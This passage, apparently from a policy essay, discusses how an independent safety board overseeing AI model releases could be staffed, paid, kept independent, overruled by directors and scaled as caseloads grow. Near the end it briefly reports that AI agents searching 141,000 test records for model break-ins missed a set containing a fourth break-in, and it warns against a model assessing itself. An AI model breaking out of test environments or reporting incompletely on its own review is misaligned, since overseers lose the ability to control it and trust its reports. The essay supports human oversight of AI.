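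The member on duty should receive the same alerts as the company's security staff. At a company with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this member would be the named person who orders the stop. Events outside the company can also create urgent work. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release, because of a US government export-control directive. When access resumed, a board might have had to decide quickly whether the models still met the conditions of its approval.

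The quarterly record can be two pages on who decided what and how long they took. It can be much shorter than Anthropic's August risk report, which ran to 186 pages, because much of that report was about the models. Only the directors would see individual votes and secret details.

### Finding and paying the members

Schuett and colleagues expected few qualified people to be willing to work full-time, since most already have good jobs and the expertise is scarce. Recruiting gets harder if several companies try at once, because seven developers with five-member boards would need 35 people. They note that one outside board could serve several companies and build up more experience. But it would learn the secrets of competitors, and if it misjudged a type of risk, it could make the same mistake at every company it served.

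Not every member has to be an expert on AI, though. Two members could come from AI safety or computer security, and one each from aviation or nuclear safety, drug trial monitoring, and law. The analysts could supply much of the remaining technical knowledge. The two AI experts would still have a lot of influence, so they should not both come from the company the board oversees.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The typical S&P 500 director received about $325,000 in 2025, or roughly $1,340 an hour over 242 hours, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. Five full-time members at that rate would cost about $11 million a year. Ten staff at an assumed $700,000 each would bring the total to around $18 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in less than five hours.

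Independence is a harder problem because the company pays the people who are supposed to restrain it. The charter could require the company to put the money into a trust two years ahead, which might have helped Meta's Oversight Board in 2026, and fix salaries for the whole term. Members should hold no shares in the company or its competitors and should agree not to work for any of them for a year after leaving the board. The trust could pay them for that year. This restriction would make it harder to recruit younger researchers, who may not want to stay away from the field's best-known companies for six years.

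These measures ensure that no member loses a salary over a single refusal, but they don't make members fully independent, because a company that dislikes the board can still decline to renew the arrangement.

### Delay and competitors

Full-time members reduce the delay from ordinary reviews. Delay is the usual objection to a safety board, because competitors keep going while the company waits. A member who can give a release 15 hours a week finishes a 25-hour review in less than two weeks. An ordinary director, with fewer than five hours a week, would need more than five weeks even with no other board business. Much of the review can also run alongside the company's final tests, so a typical release might slip by about a week.

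A refusal is more serious, because it could last for months while less careful companies take the lead, as Anthropic feared when it dropped its commitment to pause. A safety board is badly placed to judge whether that would happen in a particular case, because its members know the model's dangers much better than they know the market. The charter should let the board decide only whether the risk is acceptable, and leave competition to the directors.

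The directors then need to be able to overrule the board, but not easily. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting them do so if they reach the same voting majority as the board. If the board refused a release by four votes to one, or 80%, six of seven directors would have to vote to overrule it. If the board refused by three to two, five directors would have to. The directors would also have to give written reasons, and the quarterly record would show that they had overruled the board.

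Letting directors override the safety board leaves it weaker than a regulator, and directors who share the chief executive's views could overrule it repeatedly. But few companies would sign a contract without any override, and the law may limit how much power directors can give away. One override in several years is tolerable, but three in one year would mean the safety board is only advisory in practice. The public record would at least let outsiders see that.

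### When AI speeds up the work

The number of cases will probably rise above 53. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not think it was yet twice as fast. The board's 300 spare hours would let case hours grow by about a third, but busy months would use up some of those spare hours.

Having groups of three handle internal deployments and incidents would save each member about 150 hours a year. But if the number of cases doubled, each member would still have more than 1,950 hours of work. Adding two members would reduce this to about 1,800 hours, which is still more than a full-time year.

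AI tools could do some of the reading, but they can miss important evidence. Anthropic used AI agents to search its 141,000 test records for break-ins, and the search missed a set of records that included the fourth break-in. Staff found the set later while assembling material to share with METR. A board that relied on such searches would need its analysts to check a sample by hand, and should avoid using the model under review to assess itself.

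The worst response to a growing caseload would be to keep the same five members and cut the hours per case, because outsiders would see no difference in the approvals. The charter could limit each member to 45 hours a week, averaged over three months. If members exceed that limit, the company would have to pay for more members or start fewer operations.
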